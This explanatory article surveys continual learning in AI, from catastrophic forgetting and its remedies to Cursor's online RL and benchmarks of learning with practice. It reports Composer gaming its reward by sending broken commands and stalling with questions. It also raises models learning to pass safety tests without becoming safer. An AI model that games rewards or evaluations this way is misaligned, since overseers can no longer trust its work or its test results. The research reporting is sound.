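> Will an AI system pass this trial by the end of 2030? Twelve video channels that have never published anything each employ the AI and a professional editor for 26 weeks. Each week, both edit the same footage and get the same comments from the owner. The AI may keep notes or update its own weights, but nobody may adjust it by hand or replace it with a newer model, and it may not cost more than the editor. Each owner then supplies five new recordings. The AI, the editor and a fresh copy of the AI with only the owner's original instructions each edit all five. The owner compares the results without knowing who made which. The AI passes if owners prefer its version to the editor's in at least 30 of the 60 comparisons, and to the fresh copy's in at least 40. An organisation both bettors agreed on in advance runs the trial and publishes the votes.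 If nobody has completed a trial by the deadline, the answer is no.

The comparison with the fresh copy tests whether the AI has learned. If six months of experience made no difference and the owners chose at random, the experienced AI would win 40 or more comparisons less than 1% of the time. The comparison with the editor is less precise, because an AI exactly as good as the human editors would fail it about 45% of the time by chance.

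Two strangers who read the published votes would agree on the result, but the trial doesn't test quite what Patel asked about. He meant any white-collar work, and the trial covers one job, in which feedback arrives every week rather than after years. It also uses the owners' preferences as a proxy for the audience's, so an AI that learned what viewers like could lose to a human editor who learned what the owner likes. Because the channels are new, neither can study old episodes, as a new employee normally would.

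The trial would also be slow and expensive. By the time it ended, the developer would probably have released a better model than the one tested. Perhaps nobody would pay twelve editors for a half-year trial, and the answer would then be no even if a model had the ability. Marcus and Brundage avoid this problem by asking what is feasible rather than what someone has demonstrated, but then the answer depends on the judges' discretion again.

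## Why do trained models stop learning, and what could change that?

A neural network's training doesn't have to end. A developer could run the usual training procedure on every complaint a video channel's owner makes about an AI editor, updating the editor's weights each time. Developers normally don't do this, largely because training on new material tends to damage what the network learned earlier. A model with a single weight can illustrate how this damage happens.

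### Forgetting in a model with one weight

Training lowers a model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Suppose a model has one weight, w. On task A its loss is (w − 1)², so the best value is w = 1. On task B its loss is (w + 1)², so the best value is w = −1.

A developer trains the model on A, and w settles at 1. The developer then trains it on B alone. Each step moves w slightly in the direction that lowers B's loss, until w reaches −1. B's loss is now 0, but A's has risen from 0 to 4, which is an example of catastrophic forgetting. Nothing stopped w from moving all the way to −1, because B's loss contains no information about A.

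The developer could instead add a penalty, (w − 1)², for moving away from the old value. Training then minimises (w + 1)² + (w − 1)², which equals 2w² + 2. The minimum is at w = 0, where the loss is 1 on each task, so the model has forgotten some of A and learned only some of B. Tripling the penalty would move the minimum to w = 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 on A and 2.25 on B. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability (keeping old abilities) and plasticity (being able to learn new ones).

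Real networks have billions of weights, and often some setting of them suits both tasks. Suppose B's loss is (w + v + 1)², where v is a second weight that doesn't affect A. Then w = 1 and v = −2 solve both tasks perfectly. But training on B from w = 1 and v = 0 lowers both weights equally and stops at w = 0 and v = −1, which raises A's loss to 1. Penalizing changes to both weights equally leaves a loss of about 0.44 on each task. Penalizing changes to w alone leads to the perfect solution, but it is difficult to work out which weights the old task depends on.

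### Replay and weight penalties

The oldest remedy, replay, avoids that question. The developer keeps examples of task A and mixes them into the training on B, so the network practises both. This works well, but the store of examples grows with the number of tasks. Replay is more complicated for language models, according to *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025), because these models are trained in several stages. To keep the results of every stage, a developer has to rehearse material from all of them.

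Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a penalty that depends on each weight's importance. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, minimises

L_B(w) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here L_B is the loss on task B, wᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on A, and λ sets how much the old task matters. Fᵢ estimates how sharply A's loss rises when weight i changes. In the one-weight example, F is 2, so with λ = 1 the penalty is (w − 1)². In the two-weight example, F is 2 for w and 0 for v, so changing v adds no penalty.

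The DeepMind team tested this on handwritten digits. A network learned to recognise them first with the pixels of every image shuffled in one fixed way, then in another. With ordinary training, it lost the ability to recognise the first version while learning the second. Penalising changes to every weight equally mostly protected the first version but left too little freedom to learn the second properly. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned the second version and could still recognise the first.

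They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, one game at a time, counting human-level play or better as one point per game. Without the penalty, the agents' total stayed below one point out of ten, while with it they learned to play several games. But the method began to protect a game only after 20 million frames of play, far more experience than an editor gets from one channel's owner. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the work on image tasks in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They also found much less forgetting, though learning new tasks was slightly less efficient.

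Perfect retention may not be desirable. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) argues that when the world changes, old experience can conflict with new experience and slow learning. Under controlled drift, an algorithm that used a limited window of past tasks did better than training on all of them together or learning each from scratch.

### When a network can no longer learn

A network can also lose plasticity without any penalty holding it back. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave networks a long series of equally difficult tasks, each to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. On early tasks, the networks got up to 88% of test images right. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a much simpler linear model, or worse. The networks had become worse at learning, rather than forgetting old tasks, since each test covered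 only the current pair.

The researchers, including Richard Sutton, found the same thing in a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though the floor and the task stayed the same. By 20 million steps, it was failing every attempt, and most of the units in its network had gone dormant.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, modifies the standard procedure for calculating how to adjust each weight, which is called backpropagation. It also resets a tiny proportion of the least-used units to random values at each step, so the network has a steady supply of fresh units. On the photograph tasks, this kept the network learning for as long as the experiment ran. A standard technique that keeps weights small also worked on those tasks, but continual backpropagation did better overall on the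 robot.

The results support Sutton's complaint that standard methods assume learning will stop. They are less informative about language models, because the team judged it too expensive to study those systematically. Continual backpropagation also does not cure forgetting. In one of the main experiments, the researchers kept training on the old material so that forgetting would not confuse the results.

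### Storing new facts in a few weights

Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to prevent forgetting in language models by changing very few weights at a time. They replaced one layer of a small model with a memory of a million slots, of which each token uses only a handful. Their method then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new material and count how often it uses each slot.
2. Compare the counts with the slots that the model used on 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text.
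3. Rank highest the slots that the new material uses heavily and ordinary text seldom uses. A slot that appears in every ordinary batch scores zero.
4. Update only the top-ranked slots, for example 500 of them, and freeze everything else.

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, then tested it on unrelated questions it could already answer. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, its score on those questions fell by 89%. With low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra weights, the score fell by 71%. With their own method it fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well.

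That is a large difference, but the model had only 1.3 billion weights and its developers had trained it with the memory layer from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that are already trained, and again finds little forgetting. Both papers mainly test models on factual questions, and a skill such as an editor's sense of pacing may not be stored in a few hundred slots that other skills rarely use.

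### Models that write their own lessons

Besides forgetting, models may learn surprisingly little from simply being trained on a text. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested a model on questions about short passages without showing it the passages. It answered 32.7% correctly before fine-tuning on the relevant passage and 33.5% afterwards.

Their system, SEAL, has the model learn a passage from its own notes. The model reads the passage and lists its implications, and fine-tuning then trains a copy of the model on that list. The copy answers questions without seeing the passage, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kind of list that led to good answers. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, accuracy reached 47.0%, slightly higher than with notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

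SEAL can keep learning for a while, but it still forgets. As it trained on one passage after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually declined. It also needs a set of questions with known answers for each training passage, which a channel's owner doesn't supply with every complaint. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) tries to reduce the forgetting by training a model to choose which of its own layers to update. The reward has one part for what the model learns and another for what it forgets.

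Self-distillation builds on language models' existing ability to learn well from an example in the context window. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles. The "teacher" sees a question together with an expert's answer. The "student" sees only the question and writes its own response. Training then shifts the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's. Afterwards, the model should behave as if the example were still in its context window.

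This is one way to store in the weights what a model learns in its context window, which trained models don't otherwise do. In principle, a model could then permanently retain what it learned about Patel's style from a rewritten paragraph.

It also seems to cause less forgetting, probably because the model trains on its own responses instead of copying someone else's. By one measure, a model fine-tuned on the same expert answers moved about twice as far from the original model's behaviour as the teacher did. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on science questions, then on using software tools, then on medical questions. It learned each skill while keeping the others. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill deteriorated as soon as training moved to the next.

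In another test, they taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It got 89% of answers entirely right, and 98% on questions that used the facts indirectly. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 80% on both. A model given the right article to read scored 91% and 100%, so for looking up facts, training them into the weights nearly matched but did not beat supplying the document.

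The method took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, did worse than fine-tuning on a small model with 3 billion weights, and still caused some forgetting. The experiments also relied on expert answers. An AI editor would have mostly ordinary user conversations to learn from, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave that kind of learning to future work. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) examines how self-distillation fails in models that reason at length before answering.

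### Learning while reading

Test-time training updates a model's weights while the model is being used. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model that can directly access only the last 8,000 tokens. To retain anything older, it trains on the text as it reads. After every 1,000 tokens, it checks how well it predicted them and adjusts some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers. Other weights in those layers stay fixed to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

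An ordinary model would not be well suited to updating its own weights, because its developers trained them to work without further changes. The team therefore trained the starting weights so that the model would predict well after updating them. On texts of 128,000 tokens, the model predicted the next token slightly better than a model that could look back at the whole text, and ran 2.7 times as fast.

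However, it was very bad at recalling details. When the researchers hid a passkey in a text of that length, the model with full access found it 99% of the time and theirs 6%. This fits Patel's idea that learning compresses experience and loses detail. But each new text starts from the same initial weights, so the method as tested helps a model read one long document better but doesn't let it build up six months of experience.

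### Layers that learn at different speeds

Google's approach is to give models memory that lasts longer than the context window, which empties after every session, but can still change, unlike fixed weights. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) treat a model as a set of nested learning processes. In their Hope design, some layers update often and others rarely, and information can pass from the fast layers to the slow ones.

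That only postpones forgetting, because the slow layers still have limited room and new updates can eventually overwrite what they hold. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented an addition to deal with this. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, describe a system that alternates between taking in new information and "sleeping", when it takes in little or nothing. Sleep has two stages:

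- **Consolidation.** The system switches on some unused weights in a slower layer and trains them to reproduce what a faster layer has learned. The older weights in the slower layer stay protected.
- **Dreaming.** The model writes its own practice material about what it has recently learned, and reinforcement learning favours material that improves its performance.

This is close to the sleep-like phase that Karpathy said language models lacked. In one experiment, models were given material on two languages they had not seen in training, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied on its context window alone lost most of its ability to translate them. Hope with three levels of consolidation translated them nearly as well as when it learned each language separately.

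On the kind of passage questions used to test SEAL, the full system scored 48.9%, compared with 46.7% for SEAL and 35.7% for the system without dreaming. So most of its success with new facts seems to come from writing its own training data, as SEAL does, and the new architecture adds a little more. Consolidation also requires spare weights. Behrouz and colleagues ran only short experiments, mostly on small models, and a system that consolidated every night for years would presumably need to keep adding weights or discard something.

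### Different kinds of change

These experiments are hard to compare because each team chose its own tests. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests eight methods with the same procedure. Some change the weights by fine-tuning, self-distillation or reinforcement learning. Others leave the weights alone and improve the model's written instructions or keep a "playbook" of advice. Two compress what the model has read into a small set of weights. The paper tests all eight on four kinds of change in a model's situation.

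| What changes | The test | What helped | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kind of task | Using tools, then finance questions, then biology questions | Self-distillation finished at or above its starting score on all three | Rewriting the instructions raised the finance score by almost 40%, but most of this vanished during biology |
| Particular facts | Monthly changes to Wikipedia | Reinforcement learning picked up some changes without damaging other facts | Self-distillation roughly halved the score on facts that had not changed |
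| Slow, noisy trends | Predicting from annual reports whether a share price will rise | Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years, from about 50% before training | Reinforcement learning and rewritten instructions made predictions for later years worse |
| The results of the model's own actions | Chains of linked steps in an email program | A playbook and ordinary fine-tuning both helped | Success was still close to zero on chains of ten steps |

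No method did well everywhere, and the paper concludes that continual learning is not a single capability. A method cautious enough to learn from noisy trends may be too cautious to learn a new fact. With noisy trends, a model must not react too strongly to any one example, but when a company gets a new chief executive, it must change its answer at once and leave its other beliefs alone.

An AI editor would face all four kinds of change. It might have to learn new editing software, remember that the channel has a new logo, notice a gradual shift in what viewers enjoy, and keep track of its half-finished projects. A company could truthfully announce progress on one of these while the editor was still very bad at the others.

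The ranking of methods is less certain than the general conclusion. Most of the tests use one small model, Qwen3-8B, and the email test covers only two of the methods. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* also changes self-distillation. In Shenfeld and colleagues' version, the teacher sees the new material. Here, the teacher is the model from before the latest stage, so it pulls the student back towards its old answers. This may partly explain why self-distillation did poorly on changed facts. Some effects were also small. For example, reinforcement learning improved the score on changed facts by an average of only 1.6 points.

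### Products that already learn from use

At least one company updates a model's weights based on what users do. Cursor makes a program for writing code, and its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company trains Tab on whether users accept its suggestions.

In Cursor's simplified example of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and making no suggestion earns 0. If a user will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for making it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Training therefore teaches the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor can release a new version and collect the data for the next training step in about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor,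 and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor has since applied the idea to Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL* describes a cycle in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from real sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights and tests the result. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison test with real users, 2.28% more of the new version's edits stayed in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

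So at least one deployed model no longer goes months between weight updates. Composer's training is close to the mechanism in Manifold's question about online learning, though that question also requires a top-ten model. But Cursor uses all its users' reactions to train one shared model. If most programmers like short comments and one prefers long ones, the shared weights will move towards short comments.

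A human editor, by contrast, learns what this particular owner wants, even if every other owner would disagree. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. A developer could go further and train a small set of extra weights for each user, which is roughly what Greenblatt thought would be enough for Patel's podcast tasks. Pooled learning could still help Patel indirectly by producing a model that is better at editing in general and so needs fewer corrections, though it wouldn't remember the corrections he had already made.

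### Why learning from one user is harder

One user provides very little data, and might state a preference in only a single message. Lin and colleagues warn that repeated training on such a narrow example can make a model collapse or lose general abilities. In their trivia experiment, they had to paraphrase each fact to fill a batch of 64 training examples. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is easy to paraphrase, but "this cut feels late" is harder because the model has to work out which other cuts the complaint applies to.

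Feedback is also noisy. A programmer may keep a bad edit because they are in a hurry, or reject a good one because their plans changed. Jackson and colleagues need large batches of feedback to detect progress despite this noise, and one person can't supply that much.

A model can also learn to exploit flaws in how a developer turns feedback into rewards. Cursor at first ignored examples where Composer had tried to use a tool incorrectly. Composer then began to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since this avoided a bad score. Later, it started asking questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. A developer might not notice a similar problem in one user's private copy of a model.

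Updating a model's weights also takes time and compute. In SEAL, testing one set of self-written notes takes 30 to 45 seconds because the system has to fine-tune a model and then examine it. The main experiment used two rounds of 50 passages with five sets of notes each, so running these tests one after another would take roughly four to six hours. Updating while answering can also take a lot of compute, which is why *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) avoids calculating full updates through every adapted layer. Keeping notes outside the weights takes less compute, and an owner can read and correct them, so a company needs a good reason to change a user's weights instead.

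### Testing a model that keeps changing

A safety test evaluates a model as it was when tested, so the result stays valid until the next version if the weights don't change after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that this stops being true once a model learns from its users.

The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to write malicious software. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it may gradually refuse less often without anyone attacking it, while its official test results would still describe the earlier, stricter model.

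This case is invented, but the forgetting experiments make it plausible. Training on trivia badly damaged a model's ability to answer unrelated questions, and a model's refusals are stored in the same kind of weights as its other behaviour. Composer's broken commands also show that learning from real use can produce behaviour developers did not intend.

Cursor runs automatic tests on each new version before releasing it, which should catch some problems. Slower tests are harder to fit between releases. If outside experts needed two weeks to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a company that updated it every five hours could release 67 versions in that time. Giving each user separate weights would multiply the number of models to test.

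The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that developers could log every update, keep safety-related parts of the model separate from the parts that learn, and repeat the tests whenever the model has changed too much from the version that passed. It also suggests that regulators could monitor models continuously instead of approving them once. But if tests are frequent, a model that also learns from them may learn to pass them without becoming safer.

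Some of the methods above might make this easier. Sparse memory fine-tuning changes a known, limited set of slots, so a developer could record the old values and restore them. But a small change to the weights could still cause a large change in behaviour, and according to the essay, nobody has fully developed any of its proposals. A company that can make a model learn safely from millions of pooled sessions may therefore still hesitate to let each customer's copy change on its own.

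## Do current AI systems get better with practice?

An AI editor with fixed weights might still improve by using notes or a full record of its past sessions. In 2026, several research groups tested whether systems like this get better with practice. The tests below all kept the model's weights fixed, so they don't cover methods that update the weights, such as self-distillation.

### Measuring what a system has learned

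The usual measure is gain, a system's score with its earlier experience minus its score on the same tasks without it. *AgentStream* (2026) uses the same definition and treats negative gain as a sign that old experience is interfering with new work.

A system that already scores 0.9 out of 1 can gain at most 0.1, however well it learns. Normalized gain allows for this by dividing the gain by the room for improvement:

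normalized gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Suppose the maximum score is 1. One system scores 0.50 with experience and 0.40 without, so its normalized gain is 0.10/0.60, or 17%. A weaker system scores 0.35 with experience and 0.15 without, so its gain is 0.20/0.85, or 24%. The weaker system learned more, but a company that needs work done this week should still choose the stronger one. The measure becomes unreliable near the maximum, where a rise from 0.95 to 0.97 counts as a 40% gain even though luck could easily produce it.

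Repeating the same tasks can also exaggerate how much agents learn. In *XferAgent* (2026), agents attempted 165 tasks three times and updated their memories from feedback after each attempt. Their cumulative success rate rose from 56% to 68% and then 75%, compared with 52% for agents without memory, which got only one attempt. But an agent without memory that solves a task half the time has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts. *XferAgent* warns that its result doesn't show improvement on new tasks.

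### Six series of tasks with something to learn

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models improve over series of related tasks from six fields. Each series has a hidden structure that a model couldn't know from training but could work out while doing the tasks. Two or three experts reviewed each series to check that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help. A separate benchmark with almost the same name, CL-bench, tests how well models use new material in their context window, not whether they improve over a series.

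The largest average gain came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, with the history of earlier tasks in its context window. The last column below shows the formula's result for its total scores.

| Series | What a system could learn | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|
| 19 bugs in two software projects | Where the main code is and which tests to run | 23% |
| 40 questions about a database | What the obscure table and column names mean | 25% |
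| 90 scans of a radio band | Which channels exist, including those now silent | 24% |
| 20 datasets on a fictional disease | Which traits predict survival across studies | 7% |
| 120 hands of poker | How each of three opponents plays | 3% |
| 12 yearly sales forecasts | How fast sales grow for each product and city | 71% |

In the database series, a system can run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers each question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer. The database has traps, such as storing electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars. A system that remembers these traps may need only one query for a later question. After the twentieth question, electronics gets a new column of updated prices, but the old column stays, so an old query still runs and returns an outdated price.

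Almost every system went through each series five times with its memory intact and once with its memory wiped after every task. Sonnet's average normalized gain was 25.4%, but without the sales forecasts it would be about 16%. The gains in poker and survival estimates are small enough to be luck.

Some of the gain also comes from having more information, not more skill. In the sales series, each task supplies only one store's records from the past year, so a system that kept the earlier records has more data. In the radio series, a list of every channel seen so far would help a lot. An employee who keeps good files has the same advantage, but Patel was thinking of an editor whose judgement improves.

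Asawa and colleagues concluded that plain in-context learning beat systems designed to manage memory. It did with Sonnet, which gained less (18.2%) when given a notepad. ACE, which maintains a playbook of advice, gained only 8.6% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and cost more than any other system, about $63 per run. But Mem0, which picks out memories and retrieves the relevant ones, gained 20.2% with GPT-5.4, against 20.1% for the same model with its full history. The margins of error there are six to nine percentage points, so the experiment supports the weaker conclusion that more elaborate memory doesn't reliably help.

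Notes can even make performance worse. Sonnet won about 317 big blinds (the larger of poker's two forced bets) in 120 hands when it started every hand fresh, but only about 115 when it had a notepad. The opponents changed several times during the series, so advice written for one may have been wrong for the next.

In the database series, systems often held on to early wrong beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. In the sales series, one agent revised its beliefs too readily. After deciding that it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, it predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. After one more round of feedback, it predicted that sales would grow from 321 to 580 in four years. An agent working on the disease studies didn't use relevant evidence from earlier datasets. It gave the same survival estimates for 28 of 36 groups of patients because the current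 dataset lacked the variables that defined those groups.

These results describe models from April 2026 or earlier. In late November, the live leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* still listed the same 12 systems, although the company was already ranking GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on other tests. The leaderboard's figures were slightly different, with a top gain of 24.1%, and Mem0 ranked above plain in-context learning for GPT-5.4. Snorkel AI was still preparing a comparison with people, so it isn't clear whether 25% is a poor result or close to what a person would manage.

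### Thirty games without improvement

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, based its test, EBR-bench, on the board game Earthborne Rangers. A player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives using a deck of 24 cards chosen beforehand. Obstacles and hostile creatures cause fatigue, which removes cards from the deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The test covers the first five in-game days, which take an experienced person two to four hours, and a player can complete up to 21 objectives.

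The game is obscure enough that models probably didn't memorise it in training, and it requires little spatial reasoning. Epoch gave each AI system the rulebook, a card database, a map and a place to keep notes. Each system played 10 or 30 games, and only the last fifth counted, so it could experiment in the earlier ones.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) reported almost no learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored about the same after 30 games as at the start, far below an expert who had completed 20 objectives. The newest models outscored those from a year earlier only because they started higher. Epoch AI guessed that human beginners would complete between zero and eight objectives, usually near the low end, so the newest models probably played their first game better than many beginners. Comparing only first attempts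 would therefore have made the models look promising.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 didn't get much better at avoiding fatigue. Both took 2.1 points per round, which left them about eight rounds a day. An expert takes about 0.6, which allows about 15 rounds, and random play incurs 3.5. The models also experimented too little. A player may complete twice as many objectives with the best deck as with the worst, and there are at least 32 broad types of deck, yet each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games.

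Poor notes were only part of the explanation. When the testers supplied a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of, the models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with more specific instructions helped more.

### An audit and a human comparison

Epoch hired Generality Labs, an organisation that audits benchmarks, to examine the first version of the test. The auditors found no particular flaws in the game as a task for AI, though they did find a software bug, which Epoch fixed. They were more critical of it as a test of continual learning, and thought its design kept models from showing what they could do. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* gives the organisation's answers:

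| Auditors' suggestion | Epoch's answer |
|---|---|
| Switch off notes or compaction to see what each contributes | Compared long runs with two-game runs instead, because a model compacts its context several times in a single game |
| Make models reorganise their notes, which contained contradictions and irrelevant anecdotes | Declined, because keeping one's own notes in order is part of the ability |
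| Allow many more games | Tried 18, then stopped because the extra games cost a lot and had little effect |
| Warn models before compaction, and schedule it between games | Declined, because coping with compaction is part of the ability |
| Use one compaction method for every model | Declined, because people would normally use each developer's own method |

Epoch AI accepts that the test probably doesn't measure the most that models could learn. Its answers make sense if the question is how well a model learns with little help, but they leave open what a better harness could achieve. Settings that seem minor can matter a lot. In August, compacting GPT-5.5's context when less of the window was full raised its score by 13.3 percentage points, or almost three objectives.

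The two-game comparison was the most important change. In the shorter run, the system is told to score as highly as possible right away. In the longer run, it gets eight practice games before the two that count. Each run's result is the better of its last two games, and the gain is the longer run's result minus the shorter run's. At the time of the audit, models' gains were either negative or too small to distinguish from zero.

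People also played the game between mid-July and mid-August, with nearly the same information and interface as the AI systems. Epoch recruited 15 players through its researchers' personal and professional networks, and two dropped out early. Their gaming experience varied, and they earned $30 an hour, with bonuses for high scores. The best human player so far has completed all 21 objectives.

Nobody can wipe a person's memory of the first eight games, so Epoch AI compared people's final two games with their first two. This could exaggerate how much they learned, because they knew the early games didn't count and might not have tried as hard. Epoch AI's reviewers saw no sign of that in the records of play. But the comparison is only a rough guide to how quickly people learn the game, because it covers 13 people recruited through acquaintances.

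### One card, then five objectives

In September, GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped. According to Epoch AI's page of reports by Benjamin Ou, Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which let it avoid much of the difficulty that fatigue and travel add to the game. The best human player in the study had used the same card, and earlier models had played it without recognising how powerful it was.

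On 22 September, Epoch AI banned the card. It considered the strategy legitimate, but wanted to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model could find "one weird trick". In experiments with several other leading models, the ban made no significant difference to their scores. Changing a test after a system succeeds at it is controversial, but the rule applied equally to Astra, whose published score comes from games without the card. Epoch now reports that the leading models score above the human median on average and occasionally match the best human score.

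Astra's perfect scores may not have come from practice. It could have worked out the trick by playing, or found it in the card database before its first move. Finding it in the database would show skill rather than learning.

The July finding was out of date within about three months, because by October there was clearer evidence of learning. In one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten games than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. Five objectives is at least 24% of the room for improvement, and more if Opus completed any in the two-game run.

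The size of the improvement is less certain. The Opus result comes from a single setting, and by then Epoch AI had cut its larger experiments from ten runs to five and stopped publishing its charts of learning. It had also dropped the 18-game runs, so there is no comparable evidence on whether Opus would have kept improving after the tenth game.

### Invented rules

Models also improved with practice in *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 20 text games with rules that a player wouldn't guess. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Each player got ten attempts at the hardest games and five at the others, and the researchers compared average scores at the start and end of each series of attempts.

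On a scale that makes the games comparable, Opus 5.5 improved by 23 points and GPT-6 Astra by 24. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most, by 25, although its average score was lower than theirs. To check that memory was responsible, the researchers ran another model, Kimi K3, with and without records of its earlier attempts. It improved by 17 points with the records and by less than one point without them.

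Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game. The best student on each game improved by 22 points on average, about as much as the leading models, and reached a higher peak score than any of them. But the researchers chose the best student separately for each game, so these figures combine the results of different top performers and don't describe a typical person. People also varied their approach more than the AI agents did. After a disappointing attempt, the top three students on each game set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents.

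Half of the games are the same at every attempt, so a player can do well by repeating what worked. In the other half, the characters or layout change while the rules stay the same. Li and colleagues compared the two conditions on the same games and found that Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when nothing changed and by 2.2 when details did, while Opus 5's rate fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. Some systems had retained which menu position worked but not the reason it worked, so they kept choosing it after the menu had changed.

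One failure suggests how notes can make a mistaken belief harder to correct. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, a system tried one combination, failed, and wrote itself an instruction to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. A complete record would at least have shown how little evidence supported the instruction. Complete records worked better than summaries for Kimi K3, but for Opus 5, two of the methods that wrote lessons produced slightly more improvement than complete records did.

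Whether experience helps also depends on how much the tasks have in common. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built series of programming, research and language tasks in which a system could reuse evidence, methods or partial solutions from earlier tasks, and compared them with ordinary series that didn't guarantee this. The specially built series showed clearer differences between memory designs. In ordinary series and on separate test tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made results worse. A small gain may therefore mean either that the system can't learn or that the earlier tasks contained little that was useful for later ones.

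### Research and office work

People at work often solve a new problem with methods from an old one. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents do the same in machine-learning research. Agents worked through series of three to five related tasks, with 30 minutes per task to build a model that, for example, forecast traffic or electricity data. One copy of the agent kept its conversation and files throughout a series, while another started each task afresh.

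All five agents found good solutions sooner with experience. Kimi K3 produced its first valid solution about nine minutes earlier in a half-hour task. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents with experience led those without it by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still scored higher with experience. Opus 5's final solutions were slightly worse with experience than without it.

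Qin and colleagues conclude that keeping experience and using it well are separate abilities. In their results, the agents resemble an employee who gets started faster on each new project but doesn't do better work by the end. The faster start could still save an employer money. However, most comparisons used only one pair of runs, and the strongest agents were already doing well without experience, so they had less room to improve.

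*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to an ordinary workplace. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 projects, which cover 89 roles and have five assignments each, done in sequence. In one project, the AI system works for a company that makes computer chips. It reviews fixes to the design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, tests their security, and writes a notice to customers about faults in chips already sold. Later assignments reuse earlier findings, and the system uses simulated email, file storage and other office software.

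The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the projects. These low figures don't measure learning directly. A system must satisfy every item on a checklist to pass an assignment, and once it fails one for good, it also fails the rest of the project. A system that couldn't do the first assignment would fail all five, even if it learned quickly.

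*Continual Learning Exam* also reports a median improvement of 5.3 percentage points when systems could get feedback on a failed submission and try again. This improvement came from a second chance at the same assignment, so it isn't gain in the sense used above. To measure gain, someone would have to give the later assignments to a copy of the system that had the necessary files but no memory of producing them.

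### A week of practice and six months of work

Ten games of Earthborne Rangers would take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, or at most about one working week. A series in the machine-learning study lasts two and a half hours at most. Patel's editor, by comparison, would work about 1,000 hours in six months. A system that improves during its first week might keep improving, or it might learn the obvious lessons and then stop improving. Earlier models' results in the 18-game runs are a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

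The feedback in most of these tests is also much clearer than a channel owner's complaints. Epoch's players could waste eight games on experiments, but an editor's early experiments would reach the audience. And in a real job, weeks and hundreds of unrelated tasks may pass before a lesson is useful again.

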